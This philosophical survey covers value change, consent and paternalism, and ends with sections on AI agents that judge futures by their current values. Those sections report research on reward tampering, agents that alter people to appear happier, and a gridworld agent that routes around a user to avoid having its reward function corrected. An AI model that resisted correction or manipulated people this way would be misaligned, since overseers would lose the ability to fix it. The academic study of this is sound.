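In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), Rosa Terlazzo argues that an adaptive preference can be bad from an earlier standpoint and good from a later one. After a transformative experience, what a person adaptively prefers may now be better for her than the alternatives, even if her earlier self would have done better to have a different experience. She argues that both can be true on all the most widely defended theories of wellbeing.

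If she is right, a discredited value can still matter in later decisions. After surgeons operate on the composer despite her refusal, the serene woman she becomes may well be better off spending an afternoon quietly than at the piano. Her friends should let her spend it that way, but the surgeons can't cite her pleasant afternoons to justify the operation.

### Working toward a value one only partly grasps

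These tests mostly concern what may go wrong when values change. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) asks how people can acquire new values by their own efforts. She starts from a dilemma. If someone's new values are continuous with her old ones, she isn't really changing, but if they aren't, it is hard to see how the change could be her own work.

Callard's answer is aspiration, in which a person works toward a value she knows she only partly grasps. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) gives the example of someone learning to appreciate classical music. She can't yet hear what is good in it, but she knows the defect is in her appreciation and wants to correct it. Callard calls her reason for listening "proleptic" because it anticipates a value she does not fully see. She may bribe herself to sit through a symphony at first, as long as the bribes help her come to love music for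 its own sake. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* treats a liberal arts education as the standard case. In an interview with the magazine 3:AM, Callard contrasts aspiration with the possibility that other people and events simply made us who we are.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants have no desire for what they pursue, only an intellectual respect for it. Most people who take up music do seem different, since they usually enjoy some of it from the start. But a student who already enjoys a little jazz can also suspect that she is missing most of it, and this is the sense of her own limits that Callard describes.

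Nora Ammann works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want them to. She uses aspiration to explain when a change of values is legitimate, meaning that the process gives no reason to discount the new values. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how far the person directed the change herself and whether she could have slowed, stopped or redirected it, not on whether the new values are good. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

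Ammann illustrates this with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but has an inkling that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively, finds it difficult, and gradually comes to love the music. He could have given up at any point. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it. Although both end up loving jazz, only Daniel's change is legitimate.

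Ammann finds a third listener, Finley, harder to classify. An online recommender system keeps showing Finley videos about jazz until Finley is obsessed with the music. Finley had no inkling to begin with, and the system serves its owner's profits, but nobody coerced Finley as the cult coerced Elsa. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, so people's choices are no longer independent evidence of what is good for them. Elster raised the same problem for utilitarians, but here the system that satisfies people's wants also changes them.

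Some worthwhile changes may leave no chance to turn back halfway. Ammann accepts that her standard would exclude some good changes, such as pressing a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful, but she thinks giving it up would risk much worse.

### The tests applied to six cases

The results depend on the details, so suppose that Daniel studies jazz and Elsa joins her cult. A woman falls in love with a colleague without meaning to. A patient takes painkillers after an operation, becomes addicted, and now cares more about the pills than about his job. In one version of the composer's case, she reconsiders and asks for the implant, knowing that she will stop wanting to write music. In the other, the surgeons implant it although she has refused.

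In the table, "accepted" means that the test finds no reason in the value's history to discount it.

| Case | Elster | Christman | Mele | Sumner | Ammann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel studies jazz | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Falling in love | Accepted, unless she is settling for whoever is available | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted, if she is right about him | Doubtful |
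| Addiction to painkillers | No ruling | Discredited | Discredited | Doubtful | Discredited |
| Elsa's cult | No ruling | Discredited | Discredited, if she can't shed her love of jazz | Discredited | Discredited |
| Implant the composer asked for | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Doubtful |
| Implant the composer refused | No ruling | Discredited | Discredited | Discredited | Discredited |

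Elster's test doesn't apply to half the cases because it covers only preferences that adjust to the available options. He treats addiction as a separate problem. Sumner's test has no clear result for the addict because a drug is neither indoctrination nor exploitation, and deciding whether it belongs with them would require a fuller theory of autonomy.

Falling in love is a problem for Ammann's view because people rarely direct it and often can't stop it. Christman asks only whether a woman falling in love would have resisted if she had noticed what was happening, and she might have been delighted. Mele can accept her love as authentic even if she can't give it up now, because she could think about her feelings as they grew. A devoted father can't give up his love for his children either, and few people would call it inauthentic for that reason.

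If the composer has refused the implant, the surgeons might appeal to Mele's exceptions. They could say that she always wanted relief from her sadness, and that this wish supports her new love of calm. But the wish doesn't support her indifference to music, which is what she was trying to avoid. The surgeons might also offer to remove the implant whenever she asks, so that she isn't stuck with her new values. That wouldn't help if the implant has left her unable to bring herself to ask, because Mele counts a value as practically unsheddable when a person's own psychology prevents her from creating the conditions for shedding it.

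The implant she asked for passes Mele's test because he excuses bypassing that a person arranges herself. He also gives a case that makes this exception look too generous. Alice, an addiction specialist, makes herself a heroin addict to study addiction from the inside. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous, but finds that she can't stop. Mele thinks her craving is plainly no longer autonomous, but Weimer points out that Mele's 1995 test doesn't discredit it.

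Weimer would also require that a person now be able to recognise when new evidence calls for reconsidering a value, think it over rationally, and shed it if she judges that best. She doesn't have to be able to drop her values at will. Martin Luther may have held his beliefs autonomously even if he was unable to abandon them. But he would have needed to be able to reconsider them if someone had shown him good evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages he relied on.

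With this condition, the composer's request for the implant no longer settles whether her new values count. Suppose doctors discover that the implant is slowly destroying her memory. Her new values meet the condition if she can understand what this means and decide to have the implant removed, but not if it also makes her serene about losing her memory, even though she chose it freely.

### Manipulators who also secure approval

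A thorough manipulator would change the composer's values and also make her approve of how he had done it. *Autonomy and Personal History* raises this problem for Robert Young's similar theory, under which a desire is someone's own if she still identifies with it after learning where it came from. Severe enough conditioning could produce that identification too. Requiring consistent values wouldn't help, since a brainwasher could give his victim a coherent plan for her whole life.

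Christman's second condition is meant to exclude such cases, because brainwashing usually interferes with reflection. But Weimer notes that a manipulator could leave his victim's powers of reflection intact and plant the new values so deep that she would use them to judge everything else about herself. Mele imagines two people with exactly the same values and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, and the other got them from brainwashers. We couldn't tell the two apart by asking about their present attitudes. Harry Frankfurt seems to have thought that we don't need to. If he was right, a thorough enough manipulator could make his victim's later verdict as authoritative as anyone's, which is a good reason to look at what the manipulator did.

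Christman could put his question to the composer as she was before anyone tampered with her, and she would certainly have resisted. But in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman admits that accidents may affect what someone would have done in an imagined situation, and that people can object to a process and love its result. Someone may love being able to play the piano but hate how a crotchety teacher taught him. He would have resisted the lessons if he could, but his love of the piano hardly seems less his own.

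### Children

Small children have no earlier standpoint to consult. A two-year-old who is learning to share can't evaluate how her wish to share is developing. Mele's test would accept nearly anything her parents did to her, because she has so few capacities for them to bypass. For the same reason, it would accept nearly anything a cult did to babies. Sumner's test is too strict. He exempts small children, whose pleasures count without being autonomous, but the exemption doesn't cover the adults they become. If a woman's happiness doesn't count because her parents formed her values before she could, hardly anyone's does.

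It makes more sense to judge an upbringing by what it leaves the child able to do. Parents may teach a girl to love music and still leave her able to decide at sixteen that it bores her. Other parents may teach another girl that doubting the value of music is wicked. Weimer's condition explains the difference, since only the first girl can reconsider what she learned. This test depends much more on what the adult can do now than on where her values came from. It also needs some check on whether she has met a real alternative, because someone who can doubt in principle but has heard only one side has had little chance to do so.

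If the composer's father punished her as a child for every hour she spent away from the piano, and she still can't think about giving up music without panic, then her refusal is as suspect as the serene woman's approval. A test of history can discredit both verdicts, and then it gives no guidance about what to do.

### A pill that does the work of study

Suppose a friend secretly gives Daniel a pill that produces the same love of jazz and trained ear that months of listening would have given him. He can explain what is good in a solo as well as if he had done the listening. If he can't shed his new taste, Mele's test discredits it, but the test wouldn't discredit the same taste acquired by listening. It is hard to see why Daniel's opinion of a solo should be worth less just because he acquired his ear overnight.

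The answer depends on what the pill would have done if jazz had not been worthwhile for Daniel. Suppose that, of people who study jazz, 60% come to love it if it is worthwhile for them and 20% if it is not. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.5 that jazz is worthwhile for Daniel should raise it to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75, on learning that he studied jazz and came to love it. If the pill makes everyone who takes it love jazz, his enthusiasm is no evidence either way, and the observer should stay at 0.5. But if the pill makes people love jazz only when studying it would have done so, his enthusiasm is as good evidence as if he had studied, and the observer should again move to 0.75. The friend still should not have drugged Daniel, but that does not weaken the evidence.

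So a value's history matters as evidence mainly because some processes can fail to produce a value when there is nothing worth valuing, and others can't. This is partly why the chance to stop that Ammann requires is useful, since a bored Daniel would have gone home. Whether a value is a person's own is a separate matter. The implant the composer asks for may give her values that are fully her own by Mele's standard, but her gladness afterward is still almost no evidence that she chose well. Her reasons for asking are better evidence, since she formed them before the implant could affect them.

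## Who may authorise a change in someone else's values

Even surgeons who were certain that the implant would be good for the composer would need permission to operate on her. Normally only she can give it, and she must do so beforehand. But some philosophers think consent can also come afterward, which might let the serene woman excuse an operation that the composer refused. Others think a person's earlier decisions can bind her after her values have changed, so the composer could decide the serene woman's treatment in advance.

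### Consent given afterward

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1971) examines Mill's claim that nobody may force a competent adult to do something for his own good. Dworkin defines paternalism, roughly, as interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's welfare, needs or values. He defends paternalism by parents on the basis of the child's later agreement, which he calls "future-oriented consent". He is more cautious about adults, and asks what fully rational people would agree to beforehand as insurance against their own lapses. They might accept a compulsory waiting period for anyone planning suicide, because the decision is irreversible and people often make it when they can't think clearly.

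The composer has her facts right, so her refusal doesn't look like a lapse. By contrast, a man who steps out of a window because he believes he will float upward would thank anyone who held him back. Dworkin admits that people are more reluctant to accept interference when they disagree about values. He thinks they would accept it most readily when it preserves their ability to consider and carry out their own decisions.

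Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, made consent the basis of a theory that covers adults too. In her theory, people have a right against interference, but they can give it up by consenting before or after the interference. Afterward, it is enough that a person would consent if someone asked her or told her something relevant. Suppose a walker doesn't know that a bridge is unsafe and a stranger pulls him back. The walker will agree as soon as he hears about the bridge, so on Carter's view the stranger has not wronged him. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes Carter's conditions to criticise them.

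Van De Veer found it mysterious that consent given on Tuesday could remove a right that someone still had on Monday. He also imagined thugs who knock a traveller unconscious, so that she misses a plane that later explodes. She may be grateful, but they had no right to hit her. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that gratitude isn't consent. Consenting to something means not minding it, which Chwang takes to mean giving up any claim to complain or demand compensation. He gave a student permission to cite an unpublished draft after the student had already cited it. He hadn't wanted the citation, but he didn't mind it. The traveller, by contrast, can be glad that she missed the plane and still sue the thugs.

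By this standard, the serene woman's gladness doesn't amount to consent either. She could love her quiet life and still sue the surgeons for ignoring her refusal. Choosing not to sue would release them from a penalty, but it is less clear that it would make the operation permissible, since a lender who forgives a debt doesn't show that the borrower was entitled not to pay.

Chwang would also allow people to act on a reasonable expectation of later consent. Van De Veer had objected that lightning might strike the person before she could give it. Chwang answers that chance can upset prior consent too, as when someone tricks a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed. He is right that the objection applies to both kinds of consent. But a surgeon who expects consent because he is about to cause the patient to give it has a very different reason for confidence from one who has read a signed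 form.

### When the intervention produces the consent

Carter (1974) recognised this problem in her thesis, *A justification of paternalism*, which treats consent as sufficient unless someone gains it by "warping" the subject's preferences, or it rests on missing information or a logical error. According to Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, Carter's later article requires that the interference not itself cause the consent, which rules out brainwashing someone, distorting her desires or hiding relevant facts from her.

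The rule clearly excludes the serene woman's consent, but taken literally it also excludes the consent of a pianist who approves of her childhood lessons because they taught her to love music. Carter needs the word "warping" to separate the lessons from the implant, and deciding what counts as warping requires one of the tests of how a person acquired her values. Once such a test has discredited the serene woman's new values, her consent adds nothing. Even if the test had accepted them, she would still have consented after the surgeons ignored a refusal.

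Chwang tries to treat most brainwashing as a case of the familiar problem of deciding which of a person's opinions to follow when she keeps changing her mind. Always following her latest opinion would be a mistake, because she may have refused when sober and agreed later when drunk. The philosopher Joel Feinberg preferred whichever decision was most voluntary, and perhaps the earlier one in a tie. Chwang doubts that any such rule always works. He imagines a confused creature that loves its red hat, becomes lucid for five minutes, decides that the hat is demeaning and orders everyone never to let it wear the hat again. He has no firm view about whether they should obey.

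Neither the composer nor the serene woman is confused, so if we count their decisions as equally voluntary, Feinberg's tie-breaker favours the refusal. It can't settle the case of children raised by a cult, because they had no earlier opinion. Chwang says the answer for them depends on whether their upbringing bypassed their reason, and he leaves the details to others.

In the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), Pettigrew asks whether someone whose values have changed under pressure can authorise what happens to her next. In his first example, Holt never wanted children but has one because a partner and an unjust society insist. Looking after the child makes Holt pay attention to it, and games that once seemed dull come to seem like a way of bonding. Pettigrew thinks Holt's later consent to a second child would be fully effective. He contrasts Holt with a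 woman whose family punished every wish of her own until she sincerely wanted only to please others. If she offered a visitor an ornament from her shelf, Pettigrew thinks the visitor would do some wrong by taking it.

According to Pettigrew, the difference is how much room each process left for free agency. Holt had to spend time with a child but could still have found it tedious. The other person's family left her little choice about what to want. The implant leaves the composer even less room. If the surgeons offered the serene woman a second implant, to remove her interest in novels, her agreement would do little to authorise it, because they could have chosen the first implant to make her agree to the second.

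*Monstrous Impersonation* (Pope, 2005) argues that most consent-based arguments for overriding competent people are incoherent, and that the few coherent ones ultimately depend on doing those people good. Pope therefore thinks policymakers should stop looking for consent in such cases, admit that they are acting for the person's good, and show that the benefit is large enough to justify the loss of liberty. The surgeons would then at least have to argue that serenity is worth more than the composer's right to refuse, instead of claiming a consent she never gave.

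### Whether a life can improve without endorsement

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had a different objection to paternalism. He held that nothing makes a person's life better unless that person endorses it, a claim now known as the endorsement constraint. On this view, forcing a man to pray when he thinks prayer is worthless does not improve his life, even if prayer is valuable, so the paternalist fails to do the good he intended.

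Ronald Dworkin allowed a person's endorsement of an interference to come after it. A child whose parents make her practise the piano will probably come to agree that it improved her life, and if she doesn't, she has lost little. But he required the interference to be brief and limited, and the endorsement to be genuine. Endorsement isn't genuine if hypnosis, brainwashing or fear produced it, or if the method left the person less able to reflect on the change. The surgeons therefore could not use the serene woman's approval to claim that they had improved her life.

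*Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) calls these limits on later endorsement arbitrary. People hold many of their convictions without much reflection, and the law inevitably helps to shape them. A man may come to believe that discrimination is wrong partly because a law stopped him from practising it, and it would be odd to say that his new belief cannot improve his life. But the law left him able to think about discrimination and to go on resenting the change, which is a reason to treat his endorsement differently from one produced by surgery.

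T. M. Wilkinson argued in 2003 that, for some important mistakes, the constraint is either not credible or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Dworkin wanted. If a woman stays with a violent husband because she believes she deserves the violence, it is hard to accept that escaping him would do nothing for her until she changed her mind. A defender could say that the constraint covers only positive goods, such as friendship or prayer, and not the removal of harms, but it would then allow a great deal of paternalism.

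Wilkinson also argued that no reading of the constraint gives sensible results when people change their minds about the value of their lives. Suppose a monk believes in his vocation for forty years and loses his faith in his last week. If only his final opinion counts, one week cancels the value of forty years. If only his opinion at the time counts, he can't discover at the end that he wasted his life. If either is enough, a late conversion can give value to any earlier part of a life. If both are needed, very little has value in the life of someone who often changes his mind. The composer's years at the piano raise the same difficulty, since she endorsed them and the serene woman may not, and the constraint doesn't specify which view to respect.

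### Decisions meant to bind a later self

People also try to make their present values override their later ones. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him, because he knows that the Sirens' song will enchant him. Gerald Dworkin thinks the crew may keep him tied even if he claims to have changed his mind, because he asked them to guard against that change.

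Keeping Odysseus tied up is easier to justify because the song makes him irrational. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, recounts a variation by Tom Dougherty in which "Subtle Sirens" leave their listeners calm and reasonable but permanently devoted to the song. Dougherty thinks the crew would then have to untie Odysseus when he asked. The serene woman is in a similar position. Suppose the composer had left written instructions to remove any implant that surgeons forced on her, whatever she said afterward. On Dougherty's view, doctors should not follow them if the serene woman objected. This is uncomfortable because the first surgeons would have gained by acting quickly. They should be punished, but operating on the serene woman against her will would not undo the wrong done to the composer.

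Sun is more suspicious than Dougherty of consent that someone has tried to withdraw. She discusses a 2013 video in which a woman named Jessica stands at the edge of a cliff, attached to a rope swing, and begs her boyfriend Clayton not to push her. He pushes her anyway. Jessica had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and she was glad afterward that he did. Sun thinks he still wronged her, because nobody has the authority to deny their future self the power to protect their own body, even if that self is frightened and the earlier one was calm.

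Clayton had Jessica's consent before the jump and her approval after it, but her refusal on the cliff seems to count for more than both. If Sun is right, a composer who signed a consent form for the implant could still withdraw just before the operation. But her right to withdraw would not mean that her fear had shown the implant to be bad for her.

### Margo

A person's earlier decision to bind her later self is harder to dismiss when the later self can no longer make decisions. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described visiting Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She liked reading mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to jump around at random, and she painted much the same picture again and again. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

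In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while healthy, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has Alzheimer's and catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo can still enjoy experiences, but he thought she could no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so the last view she formed still applied. She may have cared deeply about not ending her life in dementia.

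Dworkin applied the same reasoning to autonomy. He valued it because it lets people shape their lives according to their own characters, and a person with advanced dementia can't do this. Respecting Margo's autonomy therefore means respecting what she decided when she was still able to, which he called her precedent autonomy. He allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat her as she now wishes, but insisted that doing so would override her autonomy.

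Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, defended the interests of the Margo who is ill in a 1995 reply to Dworkin. She doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape, since many take life a day at a time. She also thought that people who sign advance directives often know little about dementia. A competent patient who refuses treatment can learn her actual prospects from her doctors and reconsider, but Margo signed years in advance and can't revise her decision. Dresser thought that others should not let a contented woman die of a curable illness to satisfy concerns she no longer has.

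Mill had a similar worry about irrevocable decisions. In a passage that Gerald Dworkin quotes, Mill says that the presumption in favour of people's own judgment holds when they judge from present personal experience, but not when they judge beforehand and can't reverse the decision later. Healthy people's mistakes about living with illness also support Dresser. If Margo refused treatment because she expected constant misery, her contentment shows that she was mistaken, and her document loses much of its force. But she may have expected to be content and objected to that. She would then learn nothing new from finding out how happy she is, just as the composer learns nothing from the serene woman's calm.

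In 1999 Agnieszka Jaworska agreed with Dworkin that authority depends on more than having desires, but thought he had asked for too much. On her account, to value something, people must think they would be making a mistake if they stopped caring about it, and their sense of their own worth usually depends on living up to it. They don't have to remember their life story or see it as a whole. One of Jaworska's examples is a scientist with Alzheimer's who avoided the activities at his day centre, which he regarded as filler, but was proud to help a psychologist with research. He could no longer organise a project of his own, but he still had views about what was worth doing. Jaworska thinks carers should follow such values and help patients act on them.

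Whether Margo has authority over her treatment depends on what her painting means to her. If she would be ashamed to paint badly, or thinks it matters that she keeps painting, her present values should prevail over the document. If painting is only a pleasant way to pass the time, Jaworska's argument doesn't protect her, though Dresser's still might. Caring about an activity in this way seems a better test of authority than the ability to judge a whole life, which plenty of healthy people seldom use.

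Under Jaworska's standard, the composer has authority before the implant and the serene woman has it afterward. The composer may refuse the implant, and if surgeons give it to her anyway, the serene woman may refuse to have it removed. The Dutch patient was different because mania left him unable to make competent decisions. His doctors could treat the choice he made with the stimulator off as binding during the months when it was on.

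### Better off, as judged by themselves

A government that sets rules for millions of people can't ask each of them for permission. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that policies which steer people's choices should make them better off "as judged by themselves". For example, a cafeteria might put fruit where customers reach it first, so that more of them eat what they already wish they ate. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) treats the phrase as Thaler and Sunstein's test of when a nudge is legitimate. The phrase doesn't specify whether people should judge before or after the nudge.

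The economist Robert Sugden challenged the assumption that people have a settled view to consult. Someone may choose cake or fruit depending on which is placed in front. Thaler and Sunstein would ask what that person would choose without errors of reasoning or failures of self-control. Sugden doubted that such errors hide a consistent set of preferences, or that people who wish they ate better necessarily want a planner to steer them. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, similarly objects that the standard in *Nudge* relies on people's "purified" preferences, while behavioural economists have found that people lack a stable ranking of their options.

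Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, responds by distinguishing three kinds of case. In the first, people know what they want and a nudge helps them get it, as clear signs help a traveller find a station. In the second, people lack self-control and a nudge helps them overcome this. In the third, people would be content with the result of either of two nudges, or the nudge itself shapes what they prefer afterward, so the standard doesn't single out one policy.

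Suppose a government can either enrol school-leavers automatically in a year of service abroad, with the right to opt out, or leave them to sign up. Under automatic enrolment 80 in every 100 go, and otherwise 20 do. If 95% of those who go and 95% of those who stay come to value the lives they get, 95 in every 100 will value their lives under either policy. Both policies are therefore acceptable when judged by people's values afterward, although 60 of the 100 would lead different lives depending on the policy.

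Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that transformative experiences often make the standard indeterminate, because people might be happy with whichever choice they made. They suggest that welfarist criteria, which directly assess how well people's lives go, might settle the matter. But they acknowledge serious questions about incommensurability, or whether the goods in two very different lives have any common measure.

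Their suggestion works best when people in both lives would accept the measure. If service abroad left 15% of participants depressed and staying at home left 5% depressed, both groups would presumably count this against the scheme. The suggestion works less well when people dispute the measure. Officials who measured contentment would favour the composer's implant, but they might oppose it if they added creative work to their list of goods. Either way, they would be judging something that the original standard had left to her. Asking people beforehand would be fairer, as would letting those with no clear view choose without a default.

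### Transformative choices and interference

People who know what they want now may also know that they will want something else later. In *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift*, Ben Davies (2017) argues that this change can justify interfering with their choices. He considers three common objections to paternalism: that outsiders arrogantly claim to know a person's values better than she does, that interference is bad for her, and that it is disrespectful. He thinks all three lose their force when her outlook will change a great deal. One of his examples is a person who cares so much about her youth that she would accept large losses in old age for small gains now. Someone could stop her without claiming that she misjudges her present values, because she will live with the result when she is older and will judge it by different values.

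The surgeons can't use this argument. The young woman's outlook will change whether or not anyone interferes, and interfering protects her from a poverty she will later hate. But the composer's outlook would change because of the implant. If the surgeons leave her alone, her later self will probably be glad they did, so she has no later self who needs their protection.

The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argued in 2023 that people should usually not interfere in someone else's transformative choices. He thinks everyone has a right to "revelatory autonomy", the right to discover who they will become by making such choices for themselves. An outsider can't justify interfering by claiming to know what will be best for a friend, since neither of them knows what the experience will be like for the friend or what she will care about afterward. Strong enough reasons can override the duty not to interfere,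 but the more a choice is likely to affect someone's core values, the stronger those reasons must be.

The appeal to ignorance is the weaker part of this argument, because friends sometimes know a good deal about what a new job or a baby will involve. The right to choose seems to hold even then. The composer and her surgeons can all foresee the serene woman's life quite well, yet the choice is still the composer's. The right Akhlaghi describes also protects only autonomous choices, so it gives little guidance about small children or patients like Margo.

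A choice may also destroy the ability to make later ones. Mill would not let anyone sell himself into slavery, and Gerald Dworkin draws from this the narrow principle that paternalism can be justified when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. That principle might justify friends in stopping someone from having an implant that would make her obey whoever spoke to her last, but it would not justify stopping the composer from choosing serenity, since the composer could still run her own life.

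## Artificial agents that score the future by present values

Officials who set rules for millions of people can survey some of them first. An artificial agent that managed many people's affairs would have to compare far more possible futures than anyone has time to rate, so its designers would have to decide beforehand whose values it should use. One proposal, the current-value agent, predicts future outcomes but scores them by the values people hold now. In the composer's case, it would use her earlier verdict.

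To choose an action, such an agent first predicts what each available action would lead to, including any changes to people or to its own code. It then scores each predicted future with its current reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, even if it would have a different reward function by then. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, call this an elegant way to remove an agent's incentive to raise its score by changing its reward function.

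Let S_t be the state of the world at a later time t, and R_t the reward function that the agent will have at that time. An ordinary agent choosing at time k maximises the expected total of R_t(S_t), whereas a current-value agent maximises the expected total of R_k(S_t), where R_k is the reward function it has when it chooses.

Researchers have proposed this method to keep an agent from tampering with its own reward function and from altering people to make them easier to please. The second is harder to prevent, because an agent can read its own reward function but has to infer what a person values.

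### Protecting the agent's goals from the agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug lets it type a command that changes its reward function to one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Typing the command is the agent's best option when scored by the new function, but a bad one when scored by a function that rewards winning at chess, because an agent that always gets the highest score has no further reason to win.

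In *Goedel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical machine that can rewrite any part of its software, including its reward function, but only after proving that the change is an improvement by the old function. Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that nearly all sufficiently advanced agents would protect their goals because they too would judge changes by their present values. An agent that loves books would avoid any change that made it want to burn them, since its future self would then destroy what it now values. He allowed for a few odd exceptions. An agent might, for example, give itself a desire to take revenge even at a loss to itself, and let others know about it in order to deter attackers.

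Omohundro also pointed out that an agent's resistance to wireheading depends on what its utility function refers to. If a chess program's function refers to the number stored in its register of wins, the program can raise its score by changing that number, and protecting the function from modification would only preserve the mistake. The program can't do this if the function refers to games actually won.

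The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent that modifies itself only when doing so is a strict improvement will leave its reward function alone. Everitt, Filan and colleagues strengthened the result by defining agents for which every optimal plan has essentially this property. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent judges the future by its current function and foresees how a modification would change its later behaviour. Otherwise it might accept a new goal because the change itself has no downside.

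In 2011 Daniel Dewey considered agents that don't initially know their reward function. They average a set of candidate functions, weighting each by its probability given their experience. Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that this weighted average is itself a single fixed function. The agent's estimates change while its goal stays the same, much as the woman who stops buying fluoride toothpaste still cares about her teeth.

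### Rocks and diamonds

Protecting a reward function is a bad idea if the function is wrong. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show this with an agent that moves around a grid, pushing rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds there, but its initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A user stands on the direct route and corrects the function if the agent reaches her. The grid also has two squares on which the agent can reverse these values itself.

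| Agent | How it plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current-value agent that considers its future goals | Scores by its present function and expects its later self to act on any new one | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current-value agent that ignores its future goals | Scores by its present function and plans as if it would always have it | Passes the user, who corrects it, and collects diamonds |

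Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. The initial function gives a goal area containing both rocks a score of 2. If the user corrects the agent, it will later remove the rocks and bring in the diamond, which the initial function scores at −1. An agent that foresees this has a good reason to go around the user. Omohundro described this tendency, which in this case preserves the error in the initial function.

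An agent that ignores its future goals plans every later move as though it would still be collecting rocks. Avoiding the user would take extra steps and gain nothing, so it walks past her. It doesn't seek her out either, so if she stood in a far corner, it would go on collecting rocks.

Everitt and colleagues think the choice between these two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it. The agent that ignores its future goals can waste a lot of work, because it may spend an hour pushing in rocks and the next hour taking them out. Their guarantees hold only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the function, for instance, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

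### Two formulas for rating a person's future

In 2001 Hibbard suggested that AI systems learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. He later saw that such a system might alter people so that they looked happy more often. This would also be a form of wireheading, though the system would be altering people instead of itself.

Chapter 7 of his book offers a replacement. One program watches people, without acting on the world, until its model of them is good enough to allow conversations with a simulated version of each person. A second program chooses actions by predicting the possible futures and asking the simulated people to rate their lives in each one from 0 to 1. The model gives only probabilities for their answers, so each person's rating of a future is an average of her possible answers, weighted by their probability.

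In Hibbard's original formula, the people who would live in a future F are the ones who rate it:

Score(F) = the average, over all persons d, of V(d as she would be in F, her life in F).

Here V(person, life) is the rating that the person gives to the life. Hibbard then points out that people are part of the agent's environment, so it could raise the score by changing them. His corrected formula replaces the future person with the present one:

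Score(F) = the average, over all persons d, of V(d as she is now, her life in F).

Suppose the agent serves only the composer, whose values will stay the same if she refuses the implant. She rates her life without the implant at 0.7 and the serene woman's life at 0.2. The serene woman would rate her own life at 0.9.

| | Original formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the implant | 0.7 | 0.7 |
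| Accept the implant | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Under the original formula, the agent should give the composer the implant regardless of what she says. It would have even more reason to do so if the implant raised the serene woman's rating to 1.0. Under the corrected formula, the agent should leave the composer alone. Making the serene woman more contented would raise the score only if the composer thought it made that life better.

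Hibbard also counts only people who exist now, so that the agent can't improve its average by creating new people who are easy to please. Parents or guardians rate the futures of children too young to do it themselves.

### What the present person can't judge

The corrected formula requires the composer to rate a life she has not lived. To make this possible, Hibbard connects two copies of the model, one containing the composer as she is today and the other representing the future. The agent turns a short stretch of that future into sights and sounds. The simulated composer explores it, choosing where to look, and then rates it with a number.

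Hibbard admits that seeing a life this way is less accurate than living it. He expects people to at least give catastrophes low ratings, which is plausible, since nobody needs to live through a famine to know that it is bad. The composer's choice is harder because she can watch the serene woman reading in the garden but can't feel what it is like to be calm and have no wish to write. Paul says nobody can rate life as a vampire before becoming one, and the composer's rating may be just as much of a guess.

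A better simulation would not entirely solve this, because the simulated composer would have to lose her wish to write music to feel the calm as the serene woman feels it. Any rating she gave then would be the serene woman's rating, which the corrected formula was meant to exclude.

The corrected formula also keeps using a person's original values after they change. If Daniel spends a year learning to love jazz, an agent that still uses the values he had at the start will keep him away from concerts. Hibbard asks whether anyone would want the world run today according to the prejudices of past centuries, and thinks people would regard an AI system that served their old values as a catastrophe. Such a system would produce lock-in, meaning it would preserve an early set of values even where people would have had good reason to change them.

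### Updating the values

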